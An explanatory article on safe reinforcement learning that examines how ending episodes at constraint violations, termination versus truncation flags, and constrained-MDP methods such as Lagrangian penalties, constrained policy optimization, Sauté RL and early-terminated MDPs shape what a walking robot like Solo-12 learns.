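# Ending episodes on constraint violation in safe reinforcement learning

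## Episodes, constraints and the learner's data

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns a task by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward in total. Safe reinforcement learning deals with agents that must also respect limits along the way, such as a motor's maximum torque or the distance a robot arm must keep from people. Training usually proceeds in episodes, each of which is one run of interaction from a starting state until data collection stops or the system goes back to the start.

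The rules of a board game determine when an episode ends, but the designer of a walking robot has to choose when to end one. The episode might end when the robot falls, when a motor exceeds its torque limit, after a thousand steps, or when a person presses the emergency stop. This choice affects which situations appear in the training data and how much future reward the agent expects from them, so it can change the learned behaviour even if the reward function stays the same.

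### A robot that must walk

In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained walking controllers in simulation for Solo-12, a small four-legged robot with an open hardware design, and then ran them on the real robot. The robot has to move at a commanded speed without hitting anything with its knees or body, or striking the ground too hard with its feet. Each of its twelve joints must also stay under a torque limit to protect the actuators. There are more than 60 constraint terms in total, but the example here uses only two: the robot must not fall, and it must not exceed its torque limits.

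*SoloParkour* (2024), which builds on the same method, writes the torque constraint at joint $k$ as the measured torque minus its limit:

$$c_k = \tau_k - \tau^{\text{lim}}$$

If the limit is 3 newton-metres (an invented figure) and the reading is 3.4, $c_k$ is 0.4, and any positive value is a constraint violation. A state in which a constraint is violated is an unsafe state. An irrecoverable state is not yet unsafe, but no action from it can prevent a later violation. For example, a robot may have tipped so far that no leg movement can catch it, even though its body has not touched the ground. The two constraints also differ in how long a violation tends to last. A torque spike may last a step or two and leave the robot walking, whereas a robot on its back tends to stay there.

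The usual mathematical model for such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, a reward function, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action. "Markov" means that, given the present state and action, earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next. For Solo-12, the state contains the positions and velocities of the twelve joints, the previous action and the commanded velocity. An action is a set of joint-position offsets, which a simpler, lower-level controller converts into torques. The policy is the rule that picks an action from a state, and learning means improving that rule.

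Improving it by what measure? The value of a state under a policy, in the textbook definition that Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives, is the expected sum of the rewards that follow from it. Tasks with no natural end need one addition, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards so that the sum stays finite:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big]$$

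Here $\pi$ is the policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Solo-12's policy makes 50 decisions a second, so 100 steps is two seconds of walking. If the robot earns a reward of 1 on every step and never falls, the value of its state is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$.

No agent can wait for an infinite sum to finish. Most methods therefore take one observed step and fill in the rest from the agent's own current estimate:

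$$y = r + \gamma\,(1-d)\,V(s')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and $y$ is the target that training moves the estimate $V(s)$ towards. Using the learner's own estimate of the next state's value in the target is called bootstrapping. The flag $d$ is 0 on an ordinary step and 1 when the learner should count no future reward.

That flag does a lot of work. Suppose that the robot earns 1 on the current step and that the estimate for the next state is 100. With $d=0$ the target is $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$. With $d=1$ it is 1. The loss then spreads backwards, because each earlier state bootstraps from the one after it: a state from which the robot will collect ten more rewards before the end is worth about 9.6. The policy learns to steer away from such states although nobody has written a penalty for falling. (This relies on rewards being positive. If every step costs the robot something, an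 early end becomes attractive.)

*Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids* (2024) gives the standard record of one step, or transition, as $(s, a, r, s', d)$: state, action, reward, next state and done flag. An on-policy method, such as the Proximal Policy Optimization that Chane-Sane and colleagues used, learns about the current policy from transitions that policy has just gathered, then discards them. An off-policy method can learn about one policy from transitions that another policy collected, so it stores old transitions in a replay buffer and reuses them.

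The on-policy algorithm SARSA and the off-policy algorithm Q-learning both estimate $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, but they update it toward different targets. SARSA uses $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the current policy takes in the next state $s'$. Q-learning uses $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which is based on the highest estimated value in $s'$, whichever action the agent takes there.

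Changing the rule for ending episodes partway through training creates a small problem, because the flags already in the replay buffer come from the old rule. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by storing the raw rewards and violation signals and calculating the effect of a violation only when they build each target, so old experience is evaluated under the current rule. This method can change how a stored violation is valued, but it cannot recover steps that the robot never took because the episode had already ended.

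### What "done" decides

For years most code used a single flag, "done", to mark the end of an episode. OpenAI Gym, long the standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments, did not clearly separate the reasons an episode might end. Its successor, Gymnasium (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes termination from truncation. Termination means that the agent has reached a state that ends the task, so the value of what follows is zero. Truncation means that time ran out and the episode could have continued, so the learner still uses an estimate of the final state's value.

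One example is a race of a fixed number of laps. If the end of the last lap is treated as a termination, the agent loses nothing by crossing the line at a speed that would crash the car a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash. If it is treated as a truncation, the agent drives as though the race continued, so it finishes a little slower and in better control.

Gymnasium ties termination to states and truncation to time. The learner's target, however, depends on whether the next value is included, not on what ended the episode, so a designer can treat a fall, a torque spike or a press of the emergency stop as either termination or truncation. In *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for this part of the computation, both flags stop credit from passing between episodes stored next to each other in memory, but only termination sets the next value to zero.

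The old flag combined two independent decisions, whether future reward still counts and whether the system returns to a starting state, so there are four possible combinations.

| Combination | Next value in the target | What the agent experiences next | Walking-robot example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off and reset | Zero, or a fixed number | A new starting state | The robot falls |
| Reset only | The learner's estimate | A new starting state | The time limit runs out |
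| Cut off only | Zero | The state after the violation | A torque violation ends the reward count while the simulation runs on |
| Neither | The learner's estimate | The state after the violation | The software records a cost and the robot keeps walking |

In the popular benchmark tasks that *Learning to Locomote* (2020) examines, an episode of Hopper, Walker2D, Ant or Humanoid ends when the character falls or, by default, after 1,000 steps. A fall is a termination, whereas the step limit is there for convenience. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends frequent resets because they make the agent's experience more varied. It also recommends that the learner keep bootstrapping at the limit, since treating the limit as a failure teaches the agent that reward stops at an arbitrary moment.

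A reset without a cut-off also suits some human interventions. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert can end the episode with an emergency stop, but the critic (the part of the learner that estimates values) still uses the next state in its update. The experimenters also tried marking each stop as terminal, which cuts the next state out of the update, and set the fine-tuning reward to zero throughout. The policy still learned to avoid interventions, but its success rate at the task collapsed. Since there was no reward to explain the change, the cut-off alone was enough to cause it.

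Cutting off reward without a reset is less familiar, and the word "termination" makes it confusing, because nothing visible stops. Chane-Sane and colleagues are explicit that their terminations are not environment resets. The over-torqued robot goes on walking in the simulator, and only the reward count ends. Milosevic and colleagues call one version of this "virtual termination": reward credit stops while the simulator and the controller continue. (Both groups let a violation cut off part of the future reward instead of all of it, in proportion to its size.)

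*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) gives the clearest argument that this is legitimate. It separates an environment's dynamics from the objective set within it, and treats the end of an episode, for the purpose of computing values, as a transition with a discount of 0. White's example is a chain of three states in which each step gives a reward of −1 and a step right from the third state leads back to the first. With a discount of 1 everywhere, an agent that keeps moving right goes round forever and its total reward falls without limit. If the discount is 0 on only the transition from the third state to the first, the values of the states become −3, −2 and −1, the same as in a task that ends after the third state. The agent still goes round the loop, and the designer has added no terminal state and changed no transition.

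Where the discount is set to zero affects what the agent learns. White also tested a taxi that receives a penalty for every step and an extra one for turning. When the discount was zero for the act of picking up a passenger, the taxi approached the passenger with as few turns as possible, ignoring which way it would need to face afterwards. Its total penalty for the trip was 8, compared with 7.7 for the best route. When the discount was instead zero for the state of having a passenger at the pickup point, the taxi kept driving back to that square to escape future penalties and never delivered anyone.

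### The constrained decision process

The remaining combination, in which the software records a cost and everything else carries on, is the one behind the standard formal model of safe reinforcement learning. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave a unified treatment of problems in which one controller has several objectives, such as delay, loss and throughput in a network, and minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. The reinforcement learning version maximises reward and puts the constraint on cost. It is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP:

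$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le C$$

The cost $c$ is a second signal beside the reward. For the walking robot, it could be 1 on every step with a torque violation and 0 otherwise, or the amount by which the torque exceeds its limit. $C$ is the cost budget. Some versions drop the discount and add up costs over a fixed number of steps.

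The constraint limits the average cost over runs. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) use a test task in which an agent collects apples among bombs. Each bomb has a cost of 1, and the budget is an average of 0.1 per game, or one bomb every ten games. An agent that hits ten bombs in one game and none in the next ninety-nine also meets that budget. Whether that is acceptable depends on what harm a bomb represents.

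In a CMDP, a violation adds to the cost and the process continues, so any rule that ends the episode at a violation is the designer's addition. Sun and colleagues add such a rule to build what they call an early-terminated MDP, an unconstrained MDP in which the episode ends once the cost exceeds the budget.

Ending episodes on violation is appealing partly because it is easy to implement. Several methods that handle the constraint directly need extra networks and extra terms in the training objective, and Chane-Sane and colleagues give this as a reason robot learning has been slow to adopt them. A termination rule can edit the rewards and done flags that an ordinary algorithm already uses. Chane-Sane and colleagues implement theirs in Proximal Policy Optimization with a few lines of code.

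### Harm during training, and the data that go missing

A constraint on the finished policy does not limit what the agent does during training. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early agenda for research on accidents in machine learning, treats this as the problem of safe exploration. To learn anything new, an agent has to try actions that do not look best on present information and whose consequences it does not understand well. In a video game the worst outcome is a lost score, but elsewhere a bad action can destroy the agent or trap it in a state it cannot leave. A robot helicopter, for example, can fly into the ground. Common exploration rules, such as occasionally picking an action at random, do nothing to prevent such outcomes.

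*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines safe exploration as minimising undesirable behaviour or harm that arises from the learning process. In practice, a designer has to limit harm both during and after training, which means counting violations during learning separately from those by the trained policy.

A method can violate constraints many times during training and still produce a policy that rarely violates them. Chane-Sane and colleagues trained their flat-ground walking policies in simulation for about an hour on one graphics processor before running anything on the real Solo-12 robot. Simulated falls break nothing, so only the trained policy's violations matter in their case, and a method that falls thousands of times in simulation may still be good. If the same learning took place on the physical robot, each fall could damage it.

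Ending the episode helps less with the first count than one might expect, because the rule applies only after a measurement has passed its limit, when the violation has already happened. On Solo-12, the joint controller updates 10,000 times a second and the policy 50 times, so there are 200 controller updates between policy decisions. A check that runs once per decision can detect an overload after the motor has already carried it. Stopping then may well prevent further damage in that run, which is useful on hardware. The agent may also learn to avoid the situation in later runs, but it learns this from violations, usually many.

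Preventing a violation requires something that acts before it happens, such as a recovery controller, which is a separate controller that takes over near danger and brings the system back to a safe state. In a simple example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a hard-coded routine overrides a helicopter's policy and gains altitude whenever the ground is too close.

Stopping also limits the data the agent collects. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that moves at random from the centre of a two-dimensional maze with strips of lava. The agent wanders over much of the map when the lava has no effect, but its visits are concentrated in a much smaller region around the start when touching lava ends the episode. They call this limited state visitation and regard it as the main obstacle to learning with early termination. Chane-Sane and colleagues similarly object that the agent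 gets no information about how to leave a region of violation, because the episode always ends once it enters one.

If every violation ends the episode and resets the robot, an unsafe state can appear in the transition data as $s'$, the state a step reached, but never as $s$, the state a step started from. The learner therefore has no target for training that state's value and no example of what to do there. A large replay buffer does not help, because episodes collected under earlier policies also ended at the first violation.

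How much the missing data harms the value estimates depends on whether the episode's end is flagged as a termination or a truncation. A termination multiplies the unknown value of the final state by zero in the target, so errors in that value have no effect. If the end is flagged as a truncation, the target includes an estimate of that value, which no data from that state has ever corrected. Time limits mostly avoid this problem, because a robot at step 1,000 of a steady walk is in much the same state as it was at step 400, and the learner has plenty of data on what follows from there. But a robot that has just exceeded its torque limit may be in a state the learner has never continued from.

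Sun and colleagues argue that the missing experience is not much of a loss in itself, because an ideal policy never breaks a constraint and so doesn't need to learn how to proceed after breaking one. That is right for an ideal policy in an environment that matches its training. But on a real staircase, Solo-12's motors will not behave exactly like the simulated ones, and if someone bumps the robot, a joint may pass its torque limit even under a good policy. The robot will then do whatever its network outputs for a state it never trained on. There may be little worth doing after a hard fall, but after a brief torque spike the robot is still on its feet, and episodes that ended at the violation would have left out the steps that bring the load back down.

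## Stating what the safety constraint requires

Before choosing when to end an episode, a designer must define what "safe" means for the task. "The robot must not exceed its torque limits" could mean that overloads should be few on average, that no single episode may contain too many, that none may ever happen, or that an episode should have a good chance of finishing without one. These are different mathematical constraints, and a termination rule that enforces one can forbid behaviour that another allows.

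### Four requirements

With a cost $c_t$ of 1 for each step with a torque violation, the CMDP's constraint, written here without the discount, limits the **expected total cost**:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big]\le C$$

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) say in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this form is popular because the constraint has the same structure as the reward objective, so a learner can handle both with the same tools. The form suits harm that adds up over many runs and that someone can budget for, such as gearbox wear or the energy bill of a warehouse fleet.

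A limit on the **total cost in every run** is stricter:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\le C\Big)=1$$

This constraint suits a resource that one run can exhaust, such as the fuel in a tank or a motor's capacity to absorb heat before its windings fail. A drone that runs out of fuel during Tuesday's flight can't stay in the air, even if it had fuel left after Monday's.

Some harms are unacceptable even once, which calls for **no violation at any step**:

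$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big(c_t\le \bar c\,\big)=1\quad\text{for every } t$$

Here $\bar c$ is the highest cost allowed on a single step, which is 0 in the torque example. This type of constraint covers collisions with people. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) adds the examples of blackouts in a power grid and single bad actions that damage a machine. The threshold can also vary with time, as the speed limit does for a car moving along a road.

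Finally, the designer can set a **minimum probability of survival**, meaning the chance of reaching the end of the run without a violation:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big(s_0,\dots,s_T \text{ all safe}\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

Limiting the probability of a violation during an episode suits falls, because a hard enough shove can topple a walking robot under any controller. But even a 5% limit is demanding. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second takes 500 steps in a ten-second run, so to stay upright in 95% of runs, its chance of falling can be only about one in 10,000 per step, assuming the chance is the same at every step.

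The horizon $T$ can be fixed or random. A random horizon makes sense when nobody knows how long the robot will have to walk. If the run continues after each step with probability $\gamma$, it reaches step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$, so the expected undiscounted total up to the random end equals the expected discounted total over an endless run. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) uses this equivalence to treat both cases together. Milosevic and colleagues also let violations shorten the random horizon.

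### Two policies with the same average

*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) uses a cost limit of 25 in its benchmark tests, where episodes in some tasks last 1,000 steps. Suppose policy A overloads a joint on 25 steps of every episode, while policy B has no overloads in 95% of episodes and 500 in the other 5%. Since $0.05\times 500=25$, the two policies have the same expected cost.

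| Requirement | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total of at most 25 | Meets it | Meets it |
| Total of at most 25 in every run | Meets it | Fails, in 5% of runs |
| No violation at any step | Fails, in every run | Fails, in 5% of runs |
| At least a 95% chance of no violation | Fails, with a 0% chance | Meets it exactly |

Which policy is safer depends on how overloads cause damage. If each overload wears the gears a little, A and B cause the same wear in the long run. If 500 overloads in one run burn out a motor, B destroys a motor every twenty runs and A never does. If a single overload is enough to break something, B is much safer.

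A rule that ends the episode once its cost exceeds 25, as in the early-terminated MDP of Sun and colleagues, never stops policy A and stops policy B in 5% of episodes. A rule that ends the episode at the first violation stops A every time and still stops B in 5% of episodes. A designer who sets an expected budget of 25 but ends episodes at the first violation therefore trains against a much stricter requirement, under which policy A never finishes an episode even though it is within budget.

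Policies like B occur in practice. In *Sauté RL* (2022), Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues trained two standard methods with an average limit to balance a simulated double pendulum. The learned policies prioritized the task from some starting positions and safety from others, so the average cost met the limit but the cost of individual runs varied widely. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a simpler example, in which an agent can repeatedly go left, for one unit of reward and one of damage, or go right and end the run. If damage is limited to 5 units in every run, the best policy goes left five times and then finishes. If only the expected damage is limited to 5, the agent can go left with probability 5/6 each time, which causes 5 units of damage on average but more than 5 in about a third of runs.

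### Replacing one requirement with another

Much of the available software handles expected totals, which can also be used to limit the probability of a violation. The chance of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number of violations, so keeping the expected number below 0.05 guarantees at least a 95% chance of no violations.

The converse of the guarantee does not hold. Policy B survives 95% of its runs, yet its expected number of violations is 25, which is 500 times that budget. Its violations occur in clusters, but each one counts in the inequality as if it were a separate chance of failing. A learner using the substitute would therefore reject B, even though B meets the real requirement.

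Discounting adds a second problem, because late violations count for less. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out the loss. If the discounted cost stays within the corresponding budget, the survival probability is at least

$$1-\delta\,\kappa,\qquad \kappa=\frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T}\gamma^{-k}$$

For a 500-step episode with $\delta=0.05$, a discount of 0.999 lowers the guarantee from 95% to about 93.5%. With a discount of 0.99, $\kappa$ is about 30 and the formula gives a negative number, so the constraint no longer guarantees any chance of survival, though the trained policy may still be safe.

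Mestres and colleagues tried training on survival directly, but learning tended to stall, possibly because the signal is sparse, with only one yes or no per episode. They used per-step costs in their robot experiments instead.

### Lagrangian methods

Several methods pursue these requirements without ending the episode. The most common, the Lagrangian method, subtracts the cost from the reward at a price $\lambda$, called the multiplier, and adjusts the price during training. The policy maximises, and the multiplier minimises,

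$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]-\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]-C\Big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

Each round of training has three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and measure the average cost $\hat J_c$.
2. Update the price: $\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta(\hat J_c-C)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Improve the policy using $A_r-\lambda A_c$. Here $A_r$ is the reward advantage, the extra future reward an action brings compared with the policy's average from that state, and $A_c$ is the same quantity for cost.

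With a budget of 25 and $\eta=0.01$, an average cost of 60 raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.35. If the next batch costs 45, $\lambda$ rises to 0.55. If the cost then reaches 25, $\lambda$ stays at 0.55, which may be more than is needed to hold the cost there. In that case the cost keeps falling, say to 10, and $\lambda$ starts to decrease only once the cost is below 25. When $\lambda$ becomes too low, violations return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes $\lambda$ as a learned price of violation and warns that the policy remains in violation if $\lambda$ reacts too slowly.

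In this example, the method cannot detect the difference between policies A and B, because both average 25 and so leave the penalty weight unchanged in the long run.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced the oscillation to the update rule, which sums past errors. This is called integral control, and on its own it tends to overshoot. They made training steadier by adding one term proportional to the current excess, which vanishes as soon as the cost returns to the limit, and another that responds to how fast the cost is changing. But when Sootla and colleagues compared this version with the ordinary one in their own environments, the final performance was similar, as one would expect if the remaining problem comes from setting the limit on an average.

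Work in 2025 and 2026 has continued trying to make the Lagrange multipliers change more smoothly and adjust earlier. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates the disturbances acting on the cost and compensates for them. Its update rule includes the earlier ones as special cases and reduced oscillation in simulation, but the method has yet to run on a real robot. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the harder case where a neural network assigns a separate multiplier to each state. Such a network can spread high multipliers from a hazard to the safe states around it, which makes the oscillation worse. The paper proposes giving the policy immediate feedback on a violation, so that it can change before the network adjusts.

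In *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that a Lagrangian penalty starts only after a violation. This objection is strongest early in training, because a multiplier raised by earlier violations keeps penalizing cost for a while. They instead use a barrier, a penalty that grows as the policy's expected cost approaches the budget. If $g$ is expected cost minus budget, the penalty is $-\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log(-g)$ on the safe side, until it becomes linear just before the limit to keep the slope finite. With $\tau=5$, the slope is 0.2 when the policy is 1 unit under budget and 2 at 0.1 units under, and it stays at 5 from 0.04 units under onward.

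Hazra and colleagues use a similar curve that gives a small bonus for staying under the limit, and flatten it far from the limit so that the agent gains nothing from excessive caution. In simulated running tasks with a speed constraint, two competing methods earned more reward with two of the robots but struggled to satisfy the constraint. These changes mostly improve how training approaches the limit, but the limit still applies to average cost, so A and B remain equally acceptable.

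### Constrained policy optimization

Instead of carrying a price from one round to the next, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, impose the limit on every policy update. From episodes gathered with the current policy $\pi_k$, the algorithm predicts the reward and cost of nearby policies. It then picks the one with the highest predicted reward, subject to two conditions:

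$$J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big]\le C,\qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_k)\le\beta$$

$J_c$ is the expected discounted cost. The first condition keeps the predicted cost within budget. The second keeps the new policy's action probabilities close to the old policy's, because the prediction is reliable only for such policies. This set of nearby policies is called the trust region.

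The method comes with a worst-case bound on the violation after an update:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le C+\frac{\sqrt{2\beta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The bound is weaker than it sounds. With $\beta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the extra term is 140. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound rules out nothing. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that it loosens in this way as the discount approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks to match, and that it leaves out errors in estimating costs from a finite number of episodes. Hazra and colleagues add that the method is expensive to compute and that its approximations hurt performance.

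Two papers from 2026 address these weaknesses. Mestres and colleagues limit how quickly training may use up the remaining slack. If $g(\theta)$ is expected cost minus budget for a policy with parameters $\theta$, each update takes the direction $\xi$ closest to the reward gradient that satisfies

$$\alpha\, g(\theta)+\nabla g(\theta)^{\top}\xi+\tfrac{\beta'}{2}\|\xi\|^2\le 0$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ are positive constants. A policy well under budget may let its cost rise a little. One that is over budget has to bring its cost down. Starting from a safe policy, the violation stays, with high probability, within a margin that shrinks as the number of episodes per update grows, down to a floor set by the bias of the estimates.

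Mestres and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and then ran the policies on the real robot. On a squatting task, their method was safer and earned more reward than constrained policy optimization, and it was safer than a Lagrangian method at nearly the same reward. An ordinary algorithm with a well-chosen penalty did about as well, but it is unclear how to choose the penalty in advance. They acknowledge that their experiments used fewer episodes per update than the theory requires, so the good results support the method but not its theoretical guarantee.

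Tangri and Calliess change the requirement instead. They limit the probability that a run exceeds its budget to $\delta$, using only the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the total cost. By Cantelli's inequality, it is enough that

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\delta}-1\Big)\sigma^2\le (C-\mu)^2,\qquad \mu\le C$$

This does separate the two policies. With a budget of 25, policy A has no variance and passes with both sides equal to zero, while policy B has a variance of 11,875 and fails. However, the test is conservative. A policy that incurs a cost of 500 in 4% of runs and nothing in the rest also fails at $\delta=0.05$, although it meets the actual limit. Theirs was the only method tested that reliably kept to the limit in all three benchmark environments.

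### Adding the remaining budget to the state

If a safety limit must hold in every run, the agent has to know how much of the limit it has already used. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two routes through a hazard that cross halfway. Each route stays within the limit, but an agent that takes the more hazardous first half and then switches to the more hazardous second half exceeds it. A policy that observes only the agent's position cannot tell which route the agent took to the crossing.

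Sauté RL, short for "safety augmented", adds the remaining budget $z_t$ to the state. It starts at $z_0=C$ and follows

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma_c}$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount on costs. With no discount this is plain subtraction. As long as $z_t$ is zero or more, the agent receives its normal reward. Once $z_t$ is negative, it receives a fixed large penalty on every step, and the episode carries on. The designer can make both changes in the environment's code and leave the learning algorithm alone.

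With an infinite penalty, any policy with a finite expected result must stay within budget with probability one. In practice, training needs a finite penalty. On the double pendulum, Sootla and colleagues found that raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget, but at 10,000 and above some runs went over budget again, probably because of numerical problems. When the state did not include the budget, the policy left much of the budget unused and did worse at the task.

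On a simpler pendulum task, every test run of the method stayed within budget, while some runs of the Lagrangian methods and constrained policy optimization went over. Even with no violations in a hundred runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. On a harder navigation task, a few of the method's runs went over budget, and its average task performance was lower than that of the other methods.

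A Sauté RL policy trained with randomly chosen starting budgets can also work with any of them later. However, Sauté RL does not prevent violations during training. The follow-up work reduces them by starting with a strict budget and relaxing it gradually, but according to that work, an agent with no model of its environment will almost certainly visit unsafe regions while learning to avoid them.

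### Limits on what step-wise constraints can achieve

An expected total lets good steps pay for bad ones. Take a torque limit of 3 newton-metres and readings of 2, 2, 2 and 5. The deviations from the limit are −1, −1, −1 and +2, which add up to −1, so on balance the joint looks safe. But the light loads on the first three steps do nothing to protect the gears on the fourth. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, therefore add up only the positive parts, over all steps $h$ of all training episodes $k$:

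$$\sum_{k}\sum_{h}\big(c(s_h^k)-\bar c\,\big)_+,\qquad (x)_+=\max(x,0)$$

The total for the four readings is 2, no matter how many safe steps come before or after them. Similarly, policy B's 95 episodes without violations in every hundred cannot offset the five with violations.

To keep this total low, an agent has to recognise danger before a violation occurs. Xiong and colleagues work backwards from the end of the episode. Let $\mathcal{U}_H$ be the set of unsafe states at the last step $H$, and $\Delta_h(s,a)$ the set of states that can follow action $a$ in state $s$. Then

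$$\mathcal{U}_h=\mathcal{U}_{h+1}\cup\{s:\ \Delta_h(s,a)\cap\mathcal{U}_{h+1}\neq\emptyset\ \text{for every action } a\}$$

A state joins the set if every action has some chance of leading into the set on the next step. The set is therefore wider than the group of irrecoverable states, from which a violation is certain. If the starting state is in the set, no policy can meet the requirement. This can happen with a walking robot, because if an arbitrarily strong gust has any chance of occurring, every state has some chance of leading to a fall. The designer then has to accept a survival probability below one or assume a maximum gust strength.

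Even when a safe policy exists, the agent has to find it. With $S$ states and $T$ training steps in total, the algorithm of Xiong and colleagues keeps the summed violation to roughly $\sqrt{ST}$, plus a term that barely grows with $T$. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt{ST}$ in the worst case. Four times as much training therefore gives about twice the total violation, and the average per step falls towards zero. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by a clear margin, the total almost stops growing. The total cannot be zero, because an agent that begins with no knowledge of which actions are safe has no way to avoid its first mistake. (These results count states one by one, so they do not carry over directly to a robot with continuous joint angles.)

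Shi and colleagues ask what an agent would need to know to avoid even that first mistake. No algorithm can stay out of the unsafe states if the dynamics eventually carry the agent from any state to any other, whatever it does. In other environments, their algorithm never violates the constraint, even during training, if it has two pieces of prior knowledge. It needs one behaviour already known to be safe from start to finish, because otherwise the first episode could violate the constraint. It also needs to know which states can follow each action, though not how likely they are. For a legged robot, a trusted standing controller might supply the safe behaviour. The list of possible next states is harder to get, because it has to include the states that can follow when a foot slips.

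## Ending the episode at the first violation

In the early-terminated MDP (ET-MDP) of Sun and colleagues, the agent can violate a constraint, but doing so ends the episode with a reward low enough that the agent learns to avoid violations. The method requires neither a trusted controller nor a list of possible next states.

### Building the ET-MDP

The construction starts from a CMDP with a horizon of $H$ steps and makes four changes:

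1. It adds an absorbing state $s_e$, which no action can leave.
2. It adds the running cost $b_t=c_1+\dots+c_t$ to the state.
3. Transitions stay the same while $b_t\le C$. Once $b_t$ exceeds the budget, the next state is $s_e$.
4. The reward becomes the termination reward $r_e$ once the budget is exceeded:

$$r'(s_t,b_t,a_t)=\begin{cases} r(s_t,a_t) & \text{if } b_t\le C\\ r_e & \text{if } b_t>C\end{cases}$$

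Suppose Solo-12 incurs a cost of 1 on each step with a torque overload, and the budget $C$ is 2. If the robot overloads a joint on steps 40, 90 and 130, the running cost reaches 3 on step 130, so the robot receives $r_e$ and moves to $s_e$. Ending at the first violation is the special case $C=0$, in which the same episode ends on step 40.

The state has to include the running cost because whether one more overload ends the episode depends on the earlier ones. Sauté RL includes the remaining budget in the state for the same reason. With a budget of zero, the agent doesn't need the running cost, because $b_t$ is always 0 while the robot is still acting.

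### Why a low termination reward works

Sun and colleagues prove that if $r_e$ is low enough, the best policy in the ET-MDP is also best in the original CMDP. Their proof assumes a deterministic system, where a policy produces one fixed sequence of states from a given start. Each policy therefore either stays within the budget or exceeds it at a definite step.

A policy that stays within the budget never reaches the altered part of the problem, so it visits the same states and earns the same total as before. A policy that exceeds the budget at step $h_\pi$ keeps what it earned up to then and receives $r_e$. The best value in the ET-MDP is the larger of the two possibilities, where $\Pi^c$ is the set of policies within the budget:

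$$V^*_{\text{ET}}=\max\Big\{\max_{\pi\in\Pi^c}V^\pi,\ \ \max_{\pi\notin\Pi^c}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{h_\pi} r_t+r_e\Big)\Big\}$$

Lowering $r_e$ reduces only the second term. If an episode has 100 steps, each reward is at most 1, and the best safe policy earns 60, then a policy that breaks the constraint earns at most $100+r_e$, so any $r_e$ below −40 makes the best safe policy optimal.

With $r_e=0$ the argument can fail, because the agent keeps the reward it earned before the episode ended. McMahan and Zhu (2024) raise this objection in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that earlier methods that end each episode when the budget runs out give the agent an incentive to take unsafe actions and collect the reward while it can.

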